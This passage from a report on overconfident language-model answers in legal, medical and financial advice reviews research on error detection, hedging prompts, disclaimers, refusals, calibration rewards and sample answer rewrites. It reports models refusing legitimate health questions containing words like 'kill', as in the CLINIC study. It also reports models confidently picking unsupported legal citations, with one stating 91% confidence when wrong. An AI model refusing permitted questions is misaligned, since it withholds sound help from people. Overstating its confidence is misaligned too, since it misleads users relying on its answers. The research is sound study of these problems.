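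Like simpler measures of agreement, semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, because the score is then 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and later work suggests it matters a great deal. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions for the bank BNY. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong produced only one group of answers, and so scored 0. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy detected errors no better than chance on finance and law questions (0.507) or on summaries of financial texts (0.492).

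Part of this failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used an overall similarity score instead of checking whether answers implied each other. With stricter grouping, some errors counted as repeats might turn out to be different from each other.

Adding token probabilities helped in some cases. A score based on them reached 0.721 on the finance and law questions but only 0.560 on the summaries. Even among errors that fell into one group, 21% to 56% looked more certain by this measure than a typical right answer. A classifier trained on both kinds of signal was the most consistent method and came first or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons. To train one, a deployer would need a set of its own answers already marked right or wrong.

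Other successors to semantic entropy try to reduce the computation it needs or to catch wrong answers that a model gives consistently. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes as a substitute that takes less computation, since they are meant to avoid most of the repeated sampling. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers were wrong even when all the samples had the same meaning. It proposes using a model's raw internal scores, which outside users of commercial models can't see. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes training a model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. In its pilot, a small Llama model had given identical wording ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations. More variety would help only where the model has some uncertainty,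 so it would not help when the model has simply learned the wrong rule.

### When no listed authority is right

Demir's October 2026 test of legal holdings, described in the first section, also covered a different kind of detector, the decision model. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. Demir gave the test's 5,314 questions to four decision models and six ordinary generative models. The right answer to 1,670 of the questions was "none of these".

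| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
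| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest unsupported picks, but it also rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. The other decision models were not clearly more cautious than the generative ones, and Gemini made fewer unsupported picks than three of the four decision models. Decision models add an adjustable threshold, so a firm can decide how probable "none of these" must be before the system stops and asks a person. They are also cheap. On the original questions, pplx-decider matched Gemini's accuracy (88.1% and 88.2%) at about one fifty-fifth of the cost.

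The six generative models might do better under other conditions. None was its developer's strongest model, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none. More reasoning would not necessarily help, because Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning models worse at abstaining.

In a pilot, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna how confident it was. When none of the holdings was right but it picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%. Asking it "Are you sure?" would have falsely reassured a user.

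Combining the two types of model worked better than using either alone. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and marked the rest for review. On the 3,720 questions he kept for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where the list did contain a right answer, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The extra model added about 1% to the cost. The check fails when both models make the same error, just as semantic entropy fails when a model makes the same error consistently.

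Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong citation is. Demir's rule for comparing systems is:

total cost = k × wrong citations + reviews

Here k is the number of unnecessary reviews that would be as bad as one wrong citation. Suppose one system makes 100 wrong citations and triggers no unnecessary reviews, while another makes 50 and triggers 200. Their totals are 100k and 50k + 200, which are equal when k = 4. At k = 10, the second system is better, with a total of 700 against 1,000. At k = 2, the first is better, with 200 against 300.

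By this rule, the combined system is better on Demir's figures once k exceeds about 1.1. That break-even point is slightly too low, because it leaves out the time a person spends on questions the system was right to flag. Counting that time would raise it to about 2 at most, which is still low for a profession in which a false citation can bring sanctions. At k = 10, the best system for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and let through about 2% wrong citations or fewer. Demir knows of no study that has measured k, and it surely differs between a firm's appeal brief and a first draft of a letter.

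### Revising an answer or sending it to a person

Revision is safe only if the new version goes through the same checks, as the corrected *Leiske* brief showed. A good revision narrows the claim to what the source supports or adds the missing condition, such as the 60-day limit when a federal agency is a party.

Some courts now require human review. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit has adopted a rule requiring it for all filings that use AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). A reviewer can find faults that no detector looks for, such as a needless concession, but the review can also be superficial, as LoDuca's was in *Mata*.

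False alarms make careful review less likely. A lawyer who receives more than 200 flags from the GPT-5 checker, about 84 of them real errors, may start to dismiss them after the first few dozen. Claude Code's flags would be easier to take seriously, but it would miss more errors. A law firm can choose between the two checkers and pay someone to read the results. A free chat service has no such reader when a user asks about an appeal deadline, so it has to decide automatically whether to answer, ask for a missing fact or tell the user what it could not confirm.

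## Suppressing overconfident wording by prompts, training and product design

A deployer can try to make the model write fewer overconfident answers instead of catching them one by one. The easiest method is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that a deployer puts before every conversation. Deployers also decide which notices users see and which questions the service refuses. Usually only the developer can retrain a model to express doubt or alter its internal activity while it writes. All of these methods can go too far, so that the service hedges or withholds sound answers as well as guesses.

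### Telling a model to hedge

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured what models do when nobody asks them to express doubt. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the subject was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to the shortened questions stated an assumption or mentioned that the subject was missing.

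The wording did little to show that these answers were guesses. Of the wrong answers to cut questions, 27.3% contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% of those to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging and asking questions.

Explicitly instructing a model to express uncertainty helps somewhat. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. The researchers scored how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared that with the model's internal confidence, estimated from agreement among repeated answers. A claim's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the two, as in the work by Gani and colleagues. The researchers averaged faithfulness over ten levels of confidence so that a usually confident model couldn't earn a high score just by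 always sounding sure.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with whichever plain instruction worked best on each set of questions. The exact phrasing of the instruction made little difference.

Longer prompts, which the researchers called MetaFaith, worked better. These describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 with a plain instruction to 0.75, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. Without the passages about self-awareness, the scores were still about 0.69 and 0.67, so at least half of the improvement came from giving the models a list of hedges.

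### Whether the hedges follow the doubt

A higher faithfulness score does not prove that a model hedges in the right places. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, and puts leading models between 0.5 and 0.7. That baseline fits a model that always sounds certain, but a model that always sounds half sure would do much better. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives these scores:

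| How decisive every claim sounds | Average gap from confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Exactly as confident as the model is | 0 | 1 |

Blanket hedging could therefore score at least as high as GPT-4o mini's 0.75, though the model may not have hedged everything. Human judges preferred answers written under MetaFaith prompts to those written under a plain instruction 83% of the time, which would be surprising if the prompts had only added hedges to every sentence. But under the plain instructions, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly related in most models.

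Hedging prompts may also make answers less accurate. *MetaFaith* found that accuracy largely held up. But *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reported that with the same kind of prompt, accuracy fell from 31% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 51% for Qwen3-8B.

A model's hedges change meaning with the subject, which makes them harder for a deployer to interpret. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* told models to hedge when uncertain, then used each phrase's average confidence to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing it. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 for the same kind of question and 0.26 for a different kind. A company that had worked out what "probably" means in its model's tax answers would have to repeat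 the work for medical answers.

Specific instructions look more promising than general ones. In Bakshi and colleagues' portfolio test, one well-chosen question worked better than a general warning. A deployer that knows its field can write specific rules, such as never giving a filing deadline before the user has named the jurisdiction and the opposing party. But the deployer has to think of each rule in advance, and users will keep bringing cases that nobody anticipated.

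### Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from models' replies. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 500 common patient questions, repeating each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the reply stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

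The trend depends partly on which models the researchers included each year. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one from 2022, and the 2025 figure averages four models. But the rate also fell within OpenAI's own series, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The researchers used the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have counted any permanent notice on a chat website.

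The disclaimers that remained weren't always where a mistake could do the most damage. Across all years, they appeared in 12.6% of replies about mental health but only 2.5% of replies about drug safety and interactions.

In Reis (2026), *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, four models answered 227 real patient messages in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 replies indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. This result differs from Sharma and colleagues' mainly because Reis counted advice to see a doctor, which they deliberately left out. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in their study, but in Reis's, 89% of its replies told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently. Reis also chose only messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom a referral is a natural answer.

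All four models rightly gave more urgent referrals for more urgent cases. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 told most of the low-urgency patients to see a professional, although a doctor and a psychologist had judged that online advice was enough at first. Telling both a patient with a minor rash and a patient with a suspicious mole "you should see a doctor" doesn't help either decide how soon to go. GPT-4o graded the replies, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.

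A notice also has to be somewhere people will read it. According to *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a *Guardian* investigation reprinted in the Irish Examiner, Google showed no disclaimer with the first part of its AI summaries on health. Users had to click "Show more" and reach the end of the extra text to find a warning, in smaller and lighter type, that the summary might contain mistakes. Google did not deny this, but replied that the summaries themselves often recommend seeking medical attention when appropriate.

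Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the warning at the top, in the same size type as the rest. That would be an improvement and might prompt more people to check, but as with any blanket disclaimer, readers still wouldn't know whether to doubt the diagnosis or the dose. Sharma and colleagues recommend including disclaimers in every medical reply and adapting them to the seriousness of the question, and adapting them is the better part of the proposal.

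### Refusals and usage policies

Refusing to answer prevents an overconfident answer, and it makes sense when the service has no adequate source and asking the user a question would not help. But as a general policy, refusal withholds sound information, such as the 60-day limit in the first section's appeal example, from people who may have nowhere else to ask.

Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, so a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. *CLINIC* (2025) tested models on legitimate health questions containing words that might look dangerous, such as "kill" in "kill cancer cells". GPT-4o mini was among the models that refused least often, while the small Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-R1 refused most often.

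Chatbots still give advice that their companies' usage policies appear to restrict. In October 2025 OpenAI barred the use of its tools for "tailored advice that requires a license", including legal and medical advice, unless a qualified professional was suitably involved. Many users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop giving such advice. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* corrected this, and the law firm Baker Donelson's note *OpenAI updates usage policies* advised businesses that the tools would keep answering as before. The firm saw the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise describes such terms as moving the burden onto users.

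OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November 2026, is clearer about who has to comply. It forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The rule applies to a start-up that sells a tenant-advice bot built on OpenAI's models, but not to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own deadline. The policy also forbids customers to imply that the AI holds professional credentials and requires human review before software automates high-stakes legal, medical or financial actions.

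Anthropic similarly requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in law, medicine, finance and several other fields, and requires disclosure that AI was involved, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a third-party summary of the version effective from 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that the requirements for high-risk uses apply when consumers see the output, not to dealings between businesses.

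The rules in OpenAI's policy could matter a great deal to a company building an advice product, because a professional who reads each answer may notice that it doesn't fit the client. They do little for someone typing a question into ChatGPT, and nothing in the policy limits how certain an answer may sound.

### A reward that favours honest confidence

Developers can go further, because they control what training rewards. As Kalai and colleagues argue, a reward that counts only right answers encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with a confidence q, between 0 and 1, and use this reward:

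reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary reward for a right answer. The second is the Brier penalty from the section on measurement. Honest reporting maximises the reward for the following reasons:

1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².
2. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q².
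3. Multiplying this out gives p² − (q − p)².
4. The part after the minus sign is a square, so it can't be less than zero, and it is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.
5. What remains is p², which grows with p. The model therefore also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about a filing deadline:

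| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.4275 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A penalty under which the honest probability gives the best expected result is called a proper scoring rule. Squaring the gap is essential here. If the penalty were the plain gap between q and c, the expected reward would be q × (2p − 1), and a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to claim 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recently proposed training rewards are not proper scoring rules, so they don't necessarily encourage good calibration.

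The logarithmic penalty is proper but has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues point out that it can reward wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn more, since its reward and penalty are both 0.

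The researchers tried their reward on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. With the ordinary reward, the trained model got 63.0% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right and had an ECE of 0.03.

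The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike the training material, the error was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the ordinary one and 0.40 before any of this training. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the new reward than with the ordinary one, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%. An average gap of 21 points is still large for anyone relying on the percentages.

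In one version, the researchers had the model imitate written analyses of uncertainty for 500 examples before training it on mathematics problems. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unrelated questions dropped markedly, possibly because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

### Transfer to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether training on one subject improves stated confidence in another. They sampled several answers from the model to each training question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence.

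The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1 mini's expected calibration error fell from 0.41–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. The next table shows its error on three question sets it had not trained on. The last column shows the error when training also included a second exercise, in which the model learned to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

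| Test questions | Before training | Trained to rate answers | Trained to rate and compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cases | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Legal reasoning | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Calibration improved on medical and legal questions, though by much less than on familiar material, and got worse on common misconceptions. That decline is worrying because people without a lawyer or a doctor often start from a misconception. The trained model got better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on all three sets, but its AUROC on the legal questions reached only 0.66 after both exercises, where 0.5 is chance.

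Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had expected this, because they trained the model on its own most common answers and never showed it the correct ones.

Training a model only to rate single answers did not make it better at comparing two questions, or vice versa. Since skills did not transfer even between such similar tasks, training a model to state good percentages may not make it word its advice more carefully, though the study did not test this.

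The researchers also tried training the model to report the level of agreement among its answers directly, without converting it to observed accuracy. On the same kinds of questions as before, its calibration error was 0.23 to 0.40, because its answers agree with each other more often than they are correct. A developer who only makes a model's wording match its internal confidence will therefore preserve any existing overconfidence.

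### From percentages to sentences

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained small models to give a confidence percentage for each sentence of a reply, rewarding percentages that matched the agreement among repeated answers. Part of the reward depended on how well the model predicted its own success at matching that agreement. A second model then rewrote the reply with hedges suited to each percentage.

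Training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 on a refined version of the faithfulness score, and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Even with MetaFaith prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The trained models' confidence figures also matched their internal confidence about equally well whether that confidence was low or high, which hedging every answer could not achieve.

Both models also became somewhat more accurate, but this depended on the training examples. The researchers had chosen questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness especially high or low. When they picked questions at random instead, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. An earlier method, which taught models to hedge using sentence templates, lowered it from 55% to 38%.

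Rewriting a finished answer can add doubt without explaining what the answer depends on. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* prompts a model with the original reply and a list of suitable hedges, with instructions to keep the meaning and adjust only the tone. "You have 30 days" might become "You probably have 30 days", which still doesn't tell the reader that the answer depends on who the opponent was.

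Training can directly reward the content that overconfident answers leave out. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) scores medical answers against a list of specific criteria. In one example, a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants and gains 8 for explaining that it may support mood but is not enough as a treatment. The model made the false claim before training but rejected the premise afterward. This is only one example, selected by the researchers, but the reward has the right target because a vague "may help" would not earn the 8 points.

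Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. Researchers look for a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model writes hedged sentences than when it writes unhedged ones, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Ji and colleagues developed such a method in 2025 to make the uncertainty a model expresses match its internal uncertainty.

Both papers on faithful wording note that steering requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents a closed model can't use it. Steering also relies on detectors built in advance, which may not suit a new subject. Strengthening the hedging pattern for every answer would only add hedges everywhere, so steering still needs another way to tell which claims are doubtful.

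### Evidence from real services

Almost all of this evidence comes from benchmarks with short, checkable answers. There seems to be no published trial in which a legal, medical or financial service changed how certain its answers sounded and measured what users then did. In one discouraging case, New York City strengthened the disclaimer on its business chatbot, but the comptroller still found the answers unreliable.

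*Editing with AI* (2025) examined how doctors in India edited a model's draft answers to patients' questions about cataract surgery. The doctors found most of the drafts accurate and well written, but too long and too formal. Some drafts also gave unsuitable instructions, such as fasting rules for a general anaesthetic when the patient would have a local one. The doctors could correct these instructions because they knew how the operation is done, whereas adding a hedge would have left the error in place.

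### Rewriting one answer

The first section described a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. Suppose a service replies: "Tenants generally have 30 days to file a claim. You must file before then or you will lose your right to compensation." Three quick ways to make this reply more cautious all leave the tenant badly informed:

| Change | Resulting reply | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
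| Add a hedge | "You may have around 30 days to file." | The figure is still a guess |
| Add a disclaimer | "You have 30 days to file. This is not legal advice." | The tenant can't tell that the figure is the weak point |
| Refuse | "I can't advise on legal matters. Please consult a lawyer." | The tenant doesn't learn that the deadline varies, or what to find out |

A better reply would be:

> The deadline for a claim about broken heating depends on where the flat is, what your lease provides, when you told your landlord, and which court or agency hears the claim. Which city and state are you in, and when did you give notice? Until you have confirmed the deadline, it isn't safe to assume that you have 30 days.

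The first sentence is limited to what the service can support, so it needs no hedge. The second lists the conditions, which would help even a tenant who never writes back. The question covers the two facts the tenant can most easily supply. The last sentence withdraws the guess, in case she has already read "30 days" elsewhere.

This reply requires the tenant to send another message, and some people will give up before doing so. The delay is worthwhile here because once she answers, the service can look up the current local rule and, if it finds one that fits her case, state the deadline without hedging. For a question with one well-known answer, the delay would only be a nuisance.
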